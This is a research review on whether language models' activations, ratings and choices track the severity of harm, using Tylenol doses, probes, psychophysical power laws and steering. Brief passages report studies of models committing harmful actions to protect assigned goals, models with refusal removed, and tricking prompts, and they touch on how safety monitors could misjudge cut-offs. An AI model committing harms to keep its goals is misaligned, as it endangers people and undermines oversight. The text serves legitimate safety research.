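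The probe therefore learns mostly from borderline texts. Once it clearly classifies both a mugging and a massacre as harmful, training does almost nothing to make it score the massacre higher.

### Why the probability levels off

The logistic function converts high raw scores into probabilities just below 1. Suppose a probe's raw score rises by one point per 1,000 mg of Tylenol and crosses zero at 4,000 mg. The probability is then 0.03 at 500 mg, 0.50 at 4,000 mg, 0.98 at 8,000 mg and 0.99999 at 16,000 mg. A plot of these probabilities would show a threshold at 4,000 mg and saturation above 8,000 mg, both created by the logistic function.

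That threshold also depends on the mix of training texts. If the researcher trains on nine harmless texts for every harmful one, instead of equal numbers, *b* typically falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. The threshold then moves to about 6,200 mg, although nothing in the model has changed.

The raw score *w·h* + *b* is therefore the quantity to study. Readers can recover it from the probability *p* as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), but only if *p* is reported to enough decimal places. A published probability of 1.00 could come from any raw score above about 5.3.

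The raw score has an arbitrary scale too. *RAPTOR* (2026) explains that when a probe separates the two classes completely, multiplying *w* and *b* by a larger number always lowers the penalty, so the weights would grow without limit. Researchers prevent this by adding a second penalty for large weights, and its strength helps set the scale of the scores. Halving all the raw scores keeps the shape of their curve but makes the probability curve less steep. In the Tylenol example, the probability at 8,000 mg would drop from 0.98 to 0.88.

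### What harm probes find

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained classifiers on activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 99, 83 and 84 per cent on three safety datasets. They conclude that the model stores safety information in a linearly separable form. But their classifier was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, which can learn curved boundaries, so its success does not test whether the information is linearly separable. They also note that their labels are binary and that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores.

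Linear probes provide better evidence that a harm direction exists. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions in 12 small models using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The average AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, was 0.982. The test set included harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, so alarming words alone are unlikely to explain the result.

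AUROC doesn't depend on how a probe scores harmful prompts relative to each other. A probe that scored every harmful prompt 5 and every harmless prompt 0 would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would contain no information about the degree of harm.

A high AUROC also doesn't identify a unique direction. Llorente-Saguer built one direction from the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens, and another from the last token alone. The two were about 73 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.29), yet each had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on activations extracted the other way. Like directions built from different sets of stories, the two could produce different dose curves.

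In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. They trained a probe for each kind on ten harmful prompts, with ten everyday instructions as the harmless comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B the 55 directions nearly collapsed into one, which captured at least 95 per cent of their combined squared length in every layer except the second-to-last.

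A shared direction would make it easier to compare scams with weapons on one scale. But if all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, as the description suggests, some of the overlap may reflect what those prompts have in common. The probes' accuracy also fell from 90 per cent on held-out prompts from the original datasets to an average of 65 per cent on new datasets.

Shah and colleagues' scores for single words are another reason for caution. At one layer, the weapons probe gave "the" a probability of 0.94 and "terrorism" 0.88. Converting these back to raw scores gives 2.8 and 2.0, so the logistic function didn't cause the odd ranking.

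Harm readings also change across the model's layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and measured its cosine similarity with the activation at the last token. For harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the reading stayed near zero for about eight layers, then climbed steadily to 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated around zero.

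This climb happens across layers within one prompt, not across harms of different sizes, and a steeper climb does not necessarily mean a worse outcome. Prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving crossed Mohammad and Bayazıt's cut-off at around layer 7, while prompts about social stereotypes crossed it at around layer 19. The difference may reflect how the prompts are written. Running the same analysis on a series of doses would show whether the climb starts earlier or ends higher with larger doses.

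### Recognising danger and acting on it

A model can represent a request as dangerous and still answer it. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether six models recognised danger and how they responded. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an activation makes the model ready to say. At the position just before the reply, they took the 100 top-ranked tokens at each layer and counted how many were on a fixed list of terms about refusal, risk and illegality.

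The main measure, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming words. A separate model then graded the replies to the 313 dangerous prompts.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Replies graded harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20% |
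| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 90% |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B recognise danger about equally well by this measure, but Qwen3-8B gave three times as many harmful replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that a grading error inflated the safety-trained model's rate of harmful replies, 35 per cent, which would otherwise suggest an even wider gap between recognising danger and avoiding harmful replies. This model tends to say that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative, and the grader may mistake the longer answer for harmful help.

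*Silent Alarm* interprets the low SafetyAUC in the last row as a failure to recognize danger. But Llorente-Saguer found that removing refusal from other models changed the AUROC of harm probes by no more than 0.003. The word list in *Silent Alarm* mixes refusal words with danger words, so the modified Qwen model may instead have lost its refusal words while still representing the danger.

SafetyAUC compares ranks between two groups, so it does not measure degree. Researchers could plot the word count behind it against dose, but the count might level off simply because the list and the 100 places per layer are limited.

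### Confidence, intent and severity

A high harm score can mean that a text clearly belongs to the class labelled harmful, that its writer intends harm, or that the outcome would be severe. Consider two requests:

- "Help me frame my colleague for stealing a stapler."
- "My toddler has just swallowed a bottle of Tylenol. What should I do?"

The stapler request is malicious but the harm is probably minor, while the Tylenol request is innocent but the outcome could be fatal. A probe for harmful intent should score the stapler request higher, and a measure of severity should score the Tylenol request higher. Confidence can change separately. If the writer of the stapler request asks only how a stapler might end up in someone else's bag, the intent and likely outcome are the same, but the evidence is weaker.

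The Tylenol prompt in the dose experiments expresses no wish to hurt anyone, so a probe for harmful intent could stay flat from 500 to 16,000 mg and still be working correctly. The "afraid" vector does not depend on malice, although it also responds to general unpleasantness.

Errors in existing probes suggest that confidence affects their scores. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested linear probes in four models on social media posts. On one of its two datasets, the self-harm posts that the best probes missed mostly used figurative language, referred to pop culture, or had a legal or news context. A person who writes about suicide in metaphors may be in as much danger as one who writes about it plainly.

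Even labels with several levels may grade confidence instead of severity. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to label difficult prompts as "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". On this scale, an obvious request for help with a petty insult could rank above an ambiguous request about a deadly poison. When the four labels were merged into two, the annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

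Using raw scores does not remove the confusion, because the raw score of a well-calibrated probe is the logarithm of the odds that a text belongs to the harmful class. Take, for example, a probe whose only input is the dose. In its training texts, harmless doses cluster around 1,000 mg and harmful ones around 10,000 mg. Both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. If there are as many harmless texts as harmful ones, the ideal raw score is −2 at 1,000 mg, 2 at 10,000 mg and 6 at 100,000 mg.

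The score follows a perfect logarithmic curve as the dose grows, but the curve's shape comes from the doses in the training texts, not from what Tylenol does to the liver. If the harmful doses clustered more tightly than the harmless ones, the score would eventually fall as the dose grew, because extreme doses would no longer resemble the harmful examples.

### Graded severity labels

Separating severity from confidence requires severity labels, which several datasets now have. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o scores each sample from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic consequences. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad medical advice into five World Health Organization classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The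 clinical scale has no level above a single death, so it suits a drug overdose better than a disaster.

Other scales combine several properties. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of three language models to assign dangerous science questions to five levels. The criteria include both consequences and intent, so a question can move up a level because it sounds more deliberate. *DisaBench* (2026) keeps more of the information by asking annotators to rate urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separately, in addition to giving an overall rating from 1 to 5.

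Agreement between raters varies widely. The comparisons below also include *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), which grades household hazards for robots, *MHSafeEval* (2026), which grades replies from AI counsellors, and *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), which grades prompts and replies separately.

| Source | Severity scale | Comparison | Agreement |
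|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1–5, for replies | Three experts with one another | Krippendorff's alpha 0.57 |
| Farag and colleagues | Four levels, from model scores of 1–10 | Human rankings of 30 pairs with the levels | 93% |
| *MHSafeEval* | 1–5, merged into two classes | Language model with human annotators | Cohen's kappa 0.33–0.39 |
| Hu and colleagues | Four levels, for prompts | GPT-5 with human labels | 92% accuracy, macro F1 0.75 |
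| Hu and colleagues | Four levels, for replies | GPT-5 with human labels | 93% accuracy, macro F1 0.36 |

The 93 per cent in *CAPSafe* comes from an easy test, because the two hazards in each pair always belonged to different levels. The *MHSafeEval* figures don't measure whether raters can tell level 3 from level 5, because both count as harmful after the merger. GPT-5's accuracy on Hu and colleagues' replies is high because most of them are safe. Macro F1, which gives each level equal weight, shows how poorly GPT-5 identified the rarer levels. Only seven of the 1,250 replies had the highest severity.

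Li and colleagues' experts agreed much more when they rated narrower properties than when they rated overall harm. Alpha was 0.81 for how executable a reply was and 0.77 for how much new dangerous capability it provided. This suggests that the experts disagreed about overall harm partly because they weighed its components differently.

All these severity labels are ordinal, so the step from "mild" to "moderate" may not add as much harm as the step from "severe" to "death". Recoding death from 5 to 50 would preserve the order but change the averages of any groups that include deaths, and a linear fit to the new numbers could give a different direction in the activations.

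Researchers often assume a spacing between severity levels anyway. Li and colleagues multiply a question's level by other ratings to get a final harm score, so level 4 counts twice as much as level 2. *From Triage to Impact* (2026) treats its four severity levels as ordinal and therefore reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This still requires numerical weights, and the common quadratic version penalises a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds a severity scale from choices between harms, and such choices can help researchers estimate the spacing instead of assuming it.

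### Could a probe learn severity?

No published study appears to have regressed a chat model's activations on graded severity of harm. Some researchers had the necessary scores but reduced them to two categories. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, a judge graded the harmfulness of replies, but the researchers labelled scores of 3 or more harmful and the rest harmless before training their probe.

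The closest result is in *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses five severity levels, from normal to critical, for 60,000 online dialogues. Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of small text encoders, not chat models. The best classifier was 91.7 per cent accurate, and they infer that language models naturally encode severity.

The distribution of the labels undermines that inference. About 39.8 per cent of the dialogues are normal and 51.4 per cent are mild. A classifier that perfectly separated normal from harmful dialogues but labelled every harmful one mild would therefore be 91.2 per cent accurate, and the reported accuracy is hardly higher. The rarer levels also matter most for a scaling curve, and only 0.9 per cent of the dialogues are labelled severe.

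Models can represent other ordered properties well. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) fitted linear probes to models that process images and text. When the prompt described the grading scale, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true labels was at least 0.756 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With a neutral prompt, it was only 0.255 to 0.365 on one dataset. A model might likewise represent the severity of an overdose much more clearly when someone asks it to grade the danger than when a cheerful user asks for more tablets.

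Ordered logistic regression would let researchers train a severity probe without assuming equal steps. For each boundary *k* between neighbouring levels, it fits:

probability that severity is above level *k* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w·h* − θₖ)))

All the boundaries share one direction *w*, but each has its own cut-off θₖ. If the cut-offs for a five-level scale were 0, 1, 2 and 6, the fourth level would span four times as much of the raw score as the second or third. The training texts should include innocent and malicious examples at every level, so that the probe can't use intent as a proxy for severity.

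The fitted spacing would still depend on how easily the probe can tell neighbouring levels apart. Treating it as the difference in harm between them would repeat Fechner's assumption that equally noticeable steps are equally large.

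## What models say and choose as the stakes grow

Researchers can also measure a scaling curve without reading a model's activations. They change the size of an outcome and ask the model to rate it, or they offer two outcomes and record which one it picks. Some of these studies have fitted curves to the answers, unlike the dose experiments. How much the curves bend depends on what else is in the prompt.

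### One outcome at a time

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In each prompt, the model is about to pick one of two shapes, with a 50 per cent chance of winning (or losing) a stated amount. The 20 amounts run from £0.20 to £12, a 60-fold range. They collected 30 runs for each of nine models trained as assistants. They treat the ratings as text the models produce, not as evidence of feelings.

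They fitted one power law to the gains and another to the losses:

rating of a gain of *x* = *β*·*x*^*ρ*

rating of a loss of *x* = −*β*·*x*^*ρ*

Here *β* is the strength of the rating at £1 and *ρ* is the Stevens exponent, with separate values of each for gains and losses. When each amount had its own prompt, every exponent was between 0.01 and 0.37.

Losses are the closest thing to harm in this experiment. The model Kimi K2.5 had an exponent of 0.17 for losses. Its fitted rating went from about −12 for losing 20p to −23 for losing £12, so a loss 60 times as large only roughly doubled the rating. GPT-4o mini's exponent for losses was 0.01, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The size of the loss barely affected its fitted rating, which was about −30 for losing either £1 or £12.

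A low exponent can reflect a jump in the ratings between no loss and the smallest loss, as well as a flattening afterwards, because every fitted curve passes through zero. Kimi's fitted curve for losses also stays within about one point of a logarithmic curve with the same end points. The experiment therefore shows strong compression but doesn't establish which formula the ratings follow.

Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated the largest gains about +50 and the largest losses about −26. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. Marks and Vollberg found the same asymmetry, and an exponent of about 0.07, in an earlier test of a base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has no assistant training. Assistant training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. A curve measured on benefits may poorly predict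 the curve for harms.

Small sums of money are a weak stand-in for danger. Losing £12 is trivial for most people, and the range from 20p to £12 has no threshold like the dose at which Tylenol starts to damage the liver. The exponents therefore should not be applied to milligrams or deaths. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the effect of context.

### The same amounts together

Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated the amounts in two other conditions. In the memory condition, each prompt included the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the joint condition, one prompt listed all 40 gains and losses, and the model rated them in a single reply.

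Marks and Vollberg then repeated all three conditions with share prices. In the scenario, the model can't remember whether it owns a stock that has risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 per cent, and it rates how it would feel to find out that it owns the stock. The table gives the exponent for gains first, then the one for losses.

| Task and model | One at a time | Earlier ratings in view | All in one list |
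|---|---|---|---|
| Money, Kimi K2.5 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Money, GPT-5 nano | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Stocks, Kimi K2.5 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Stocks, GPT-5 nano | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Every exponent rises from left to right. The same model's ratings are strongly compressed when the prompt contains one amount and almost linear when it lists them all, even though the list prompts included an instruction to treat each item as an independent scenario. The runs summarized in the middle column varied widely. Some were nearly linear, others were close to a step, and a curve that rises and then levels off fitted best in 38 of the 120 runs.

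Some of the linear ratings involved no real judgement. GPT-5 nano copied the amount, rounded to a whole number, in 25 of its 30 joint runs with money and 13 of 30 with stocks. For example, it rated a £12 loss −12. Copying gives an exponent of about 1 however the model represents the loss. Kimi's results are better evidence that comparison matters, because it stretched the amounts over the whole scale and rated £12 close to +50 or −50.

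### Separate and joint evaluation

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one option at a time, from joint evaluation, in which they compare several. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for each of two used dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the smaller, intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another number to compare it with.

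Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, describes how a set of items affects the rating of each one. In a simple version, the rating of an item *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of its position in the range and its rank:

rating = *w* · (*x* − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − *w*) · (share of the other items below *x*)

In the experiment with money, £2 is only 15 per cent of the way up the range of 20 amounts, but nine of the other 19 (47 per cent) are below it. If position in the range and rank had equal weight, £2 would get a rating of 0.31. In GPT-5 nano's joint ratings, £2 gets about 17 per cent of the rating for £12, so position in the range explains the ratings almost completely.

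Marks and Vollberg propose that models switch between two strategies. Given a list of amounts, a model can spread its ratings between the lowest and highest values, but with a single amount it has no such range and must rely on associations from training. Their results fit this account, though they did not test it directly.

If joint ratings depend on an item's position in the range, they describe the list as much as the item. Suppose a model rates 8,000 mg of Tylenol in a list that ends there, and then in a list that ends at 80,000 mg. Under range-frequency theory with full weight on the range, the model would rate the dose at the top of the scale in the first list and about a tenth of the way up in the second. Ratings would be linear in dose in both lists, but neither list would show how dangerous the model considers 8,000 mg.

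### Could the rating scale bend the curve?

A scale that ends at −50 and +50 could flatten ratings because a model that has already given +50 can't go higher. This may affect Gemini's ratings of gains, but it can't explain Kimi's ratings of losses, which stop at about −23 and leave more than half of the negative scale unused.

The other is that the model may leave room on the scale for much worse losses. If −50 stood for losing £100,000 and the scale were linear, a loss of £12 would round to zero. To give small losses a noticeable rating and still leave room for financial ruin, a model has to compress the scale, even if it represents money linearly.

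Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that they did not test for this effect. They correctly point out that a symmetrical scale can't explain why gains get stronger ratings than losses, but the scale could still be a cause of the compression on each side. They suggest repeating the task with an unbounded scale, and with a scale whose end points refer to specific outcomes.

*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up* (Yang and Chen, 2026) used an open-ended scale, but with images. In a separate conversation for each pair of shapes, GPT-5.5 gave the first shape any number, then rated the second relative to it. The exponents were between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, angle, two kinds of area and the number of lines in a texture, and about 0.88 for lightness and the number of spikes on a shape. This suggests that GPT-5.5 doesn't compress every magnitude it rates. But the open-ended scale came with a reference image,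 so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the limit from the effect of adding a comparison.

An experiment on harm could use a bounded scale in some prompts and an open-ended one in others, and include a reference harm with a fixed rating in half the prompts of each kind. If the exponent rises only when the reference is present, the limits of the scale are not the main cause of the compression.

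Yang and Chen's results for colour also show that an exponent can be misleading when a model rates the wrong property. The exponents for three colour scales were negative because GPT-5.5 seemed to rate the hue or grey level of a patch, not its position on the scale. Likewise, an exponent describes the curve for danger only if the model is rating danger.

### Choices that ignore the ratings

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a 50:50 gamble and a certain amount. When GPT-5 nano saw each choice in a separate prompt, it took 99.9 per cent of the gambles whose expected value was higher than the certain amount and 0.2 per cent of those whose expected value was lower. Four other models took at least 94 per cent of the better gambles and at most 10 per cent of the worse ones. The remaining four were less consistent.

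Choices based on the models' isolated ratings would look very different. With an exponent of 0.17 for losses, a certain loss of *S* is as bad as a 50 per cent chance of losing £12 when:

*S*^0.17 = 0.5 × 12^0.17, which gives *S* = 12 × 0.5^(1/0.17) ≈ £0.20

A model that followed this curve would therefore risk losing £12 to avoid a sure loss of 50p. GPT-5 nano has this exponent for losses, but it almost never took a gamble with the lower expected value.

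A formal comparison supports this. When Marks and Vollberg predicted each run's choices from its own ratings, the predictions were not reliably more accurate than predictions from the amounts of money, except for Kimi in the memory condition. Even there, predictions that allowed each run its own attitude to money were more accurate than those from the ratings. The strong asymmetry between gains and losses also largely disappeared. The estimated weight on losses relative to gains was between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means equal weight and people typically score about 2.

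Only some of these choices help determine the shape of the curve. In the stock task, the model always chose between no change in price and a gamble with a gain of *G* or a loss of *L*. If a model weighs gains and losses equally and uses the same exponent *p* for both, it should gamble whenever *Gᵖ* is greater than *Lᵖ*, which for any positive *p* means whenever *G* is greater than *L*. The nearly perfect choices in that task therefore fit a compressed curve as well as a linear one. Choices between a gamble and a certain loss, as in the £12 example, are more informative.

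A model making a choice always sees at least two outcomes, so choosing is a form of joint evaluation. The mismatch between ratings and choices may come from this difference in context. Marks and Vollberg do not treat the mismatch as proof that models hold two separate sets of values.

### Donations as the number of victims grows

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) used the number of people in danger instead of money. The study includes ten experiments, 16 models and 51,955 trials. In most experiments, the model has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children.

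One experiment, with 2,492 trials, set the number of children in Mali facing severe hunger at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. The models' average donation was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million, a fall of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. A logarithmic curve explained 6 per cent of the variation in donations and a straight line 2 per cent. Llama 3 70B's donations fell steeply as the number of children rose, but those of Qwen3-235B and IBM's Granite did not depend on the number.

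Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing. The term usually describes people's concern rising more and more slowly as deaths increase, whereas these donations fell. The comparison between the two curves is also weak evidence for a logarithm. Five of the six group sizes are in the lowest 4 per cent of the range, so the straight line mostly reflects the difference between the group of 3 million children and all the smaller groups.

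The $5 limit guarantees heavy compression. If the average model gave $3.29 for one child and everything it had for 3 million, the donation would rise by a factor of only 1.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03. The limit can't explain why donations fell, but other features of the task might:

- A donation of $5 buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible has no reason to give more for the larger group.
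- In the prompts, the single child has a name and an age (Amara, aged 6), while the larger groups are anonymous. Part of the fall may come from losing those details.
- The instructions told the models to answer as a person would, so they may have imitated well-known findings about human donors.

Another of Raiyan's experiments compared one sick child with a group of eight. When the prompt described every child in detail, the average donation was $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight, which Raiyan calls perfect quantity neglect. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about ten cents, so the average difference must be small.

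The donation scale could still hide some sensitivity to number. A model that leans towards $3.20 for one child and $3.40 for eight would answer $3 both times. Some models were already giving the maximum, and two of them gave the full $5 in every trial of the study's basic experiment. So although donations did not rise with the number of children, the models may still have represented eight children in danger as worse than one.

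The models also favoured one named child over millions of hungry people when they could compare the two. In separate prompts, they gave an average of $2.94 to the child and $2.78 to a general fund when the prompt described millions of hungry people. When a prompt offered both causes and asked the models to divide the $5, they gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to the fund, and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes from a different average that joint evaluation weakens the preference for the named child, but the gap in this split is $1.19, against $0.16 in the separate prompts. Seeing two options together can make responses scale more linearly when the options differ only in amount, but models can still favour the smaller one when it is described more vividly.

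### Building a scale from paired choices

Paired choices avoid the limits of a rating scale because the model doesn't have to give a number. It only has to choose between two outcomes or pick the worse one. The researcher then looks for a set of values that would explain the choices.

In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that the value of each option varies randomly around an average, and that a person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If options *x* and *y* have averages *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ and standard deviations *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ, then:

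probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 1 between the averages means the person picks the better option 76 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 92 per cent. Researchers estimate the averages from the observed percentages.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the logistic function instead:

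probability of choosing *x* over *y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ)))

A gap of 1 now gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. In both models, the distance between two options depends on how consistently someone chooses between them, so the distances rest on an assumption similar to Fechner's. If a language model always picks 20 deaths as worse than 10, and 11 as worse than 10, those answers can't show which gap is larger. The spacing has to come from comparisons on which its answers vary.

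The same choices can also support more than one curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing *x* over *y* equal e^*v*ₓ divided by e^*v*ᵧ. Suppose *v* grows logarithmically, as *a* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of deaths. Then e^*v* equals *N*ᵃ, which is a power law, and a straight line when *a* is 1. The choices don't determine whether *v* or e^*v* better measures severity.

### Lives and logarithms

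Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's model to language models. They asked each model which of two states of the world it preferred, repeated the question with the options in reverse order, and estimated a utility for each outcome. For quantities of a good *X*, including human lives in different countries, they fitted:

utility of *N* units of *X* = *a* ln *N* + *b*

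Each good has its own *a* and *b*. The researchers fit a logarithm in the number of lives as a working assumption, and use it to calculate how many units of one good a model would exchange for another. The close fit they show is for GPT-4o and the wellbeing of different individuals. They removed individuals or groups that the logarithm fitted poorly, and they do not report how well a power law would have fitted.

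The choice of curve affects the exchange rates. *N* units of one good have the same utility as *M* units of another when:

*a*₁ ln *N* + *b*₁ = *a*₂ ln *M* + *b*₂

If *a*₁ equals *a*₂, the exchange rate is the same at every quantity; otherwise it changes as the quantities grow. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The precision of such a figure depends on how well the logarithm fits both sets of choices.

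They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, so the result is evidence that activations contain information about preferences in general, but not that they contain a scale of danger.

### A severity scale for 18 harms

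*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* provides a scale for harm itself, though only for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model picked the more severe of two harmful actions, for pairs drawn from a set of 18. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The order on this scale matched the model's choice in 98 per cent of pairs, or all but about three of the 153 possible pairs.

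Such a high match shows that nearly all of the model's severity judgements are consistent with a single ranking of the harms, but it is not evidence about the spacing between them. The harms also differ in kind, so the scale doesn't show how judged severity changes as one harm grows.

The same study includes a partial test of the spacing. The researchers combined the 18 harms with 14 goals to make 252 conflicts, in which the model had to commit the harm or lose the goal. They measured how strongly the model favoured the harmful option, as a difference between the raw scores for the two answers. They then predicted this difference from a separate Bradley-Terry scale of goal importance and the scale of harm severity:

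preference for the harmful option = *α* + *β*₁ × importance − *β*₂ × severity

This formula explained 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 30 per cent for severity alone. Allowing importance and severity to interact raised the figure only to 59 per cent. The spacing therefore helps predict behaviour outside the original comparisons. But when the researchers estimated a free value for each harm and goal from the conflicts themselves, the figure rose to 81 per cent. Two harms that are far apart when the model judges severity may be closer together when it decides whether to commit them.

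### Preferences that fail as incentives

A scale can predict one kind of choice very well and still fail to predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) estimated Thurstone utilities for seven models. Three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was government policies. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

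Next, they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Language-model judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

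The version with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is not reliably different from chance. The models could write better, since they won 76.8 per cent when told directly to make an effort. When success would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries whose prompt named no outcome, so the models were not simply ignoring the outcomes.

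Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that an outcome motivates a model in other settings. Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and most of the outcomes were good, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models act as a danger grows. Still, it shows that a severity scale built from choices needs its own test before anyone uses it to predict refusals, warnings or other responses to danger.

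### Reading activations one prompt at a time

The dose experiments resemble separate evaluation, because each prompt gives a single dose and nothing to compare it with. If a danger signal levels off in such prompts, the cause may be the missing comparison rather than a limit on how finely the model can represent danger. The rating experiments can't settle this, because the compression in the ratings might already be present in the activations, or it might arise only when the model turns them into a number between −50 and +50. The straight lines from joint ratings also don't imply that a danger signal would straighten if the prompt included other doses, since GPT-5 nano often produced its straight line by copying the amounts.

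A researcher could test whether comparison affects the signal. One set of prompts would give only the dose, and another would first state the maximum daily dose on the label. The maximum has to come first because, in most language models, later text doesn't affect the activations at a token. If the signal separates 8,000 mg from 16,000 mg more clearly when the prompt includes the maximum, comparison affects the signal as well as the ratings.

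Another version could first mention another person who took either 500 mg or 80,000 mg, then have the user report taking 8,000 mg. If the signal depends on the range of doses mentioned, 8,000 mg should produce a higher reading after the small dose than after the large one. The mention of 80,000 mg could also raise the signal because it is alarming. To correct for this, the researcher could replace the user's dose with a harmless sentence, take a second reading and subtract it from the first.

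The right context for measuring the curve depends on its use. For a monitor that checks messages one by one, isolated prompts are the realistic test, and a curve measured with other doses in view could overstate how well the monitor separates a dangerous dose from a lethal one. A monitor that reads a long conversation is closer to the memory condition. If other quantities in the context shift the signal as they shifted the ratings, a cut-off chosen on isolated messages could be too high or too low for that monitor.

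## What happens when the signal's strength is changed

The dose experiments, which vary the amount of a drug in a message, measure danger signals without altering them, so they can't show whether the signals affect what a model does. To test this, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and recording how its output changes. They can vary how much of the direction they add, which this report calls the "strength".

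### Two curves in a row

If *d* is a danger direction of length 1, steering with strength *α* replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αd*. The danger signal at that layer then rises by exactly *α*. Plotting the behaviour against *α* gives a response curve, which is separate from the scaling curve that links the dose to the signal. What the user sees depends on both:

dose → signal → behaviour

The two curves can have very different shapes. Take the logarithmic signal from the earlier Tylenol table, which is 0 at 500 mg and rises by 0.2 with each doubling. Suppose that the chance of the model telling the user to get emergency help is:

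*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(*s* − 0.5)))

The chance is then 12 per cent at 2,000 mg, 88 per cent at 4,000 mg and 99.8 per cent at 8,000 mg. The advice changes abruptly around 2,800 mg, although the signal rises smoothly there. Combining the two curves again gives a Hill curve. A sudden change in a model's advice is therefore not evidence of a jump in its danger signal, nor is unchanging advice evidence of saturation, since the signal in this example keeps rising above 8,000 mg.

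A steep response curve cannot restore differences that the signal has lost. It magnifies the signal's random variation as well as its rise with dose, so doses that produce overlapping signal values also produce overlapping behaviour.

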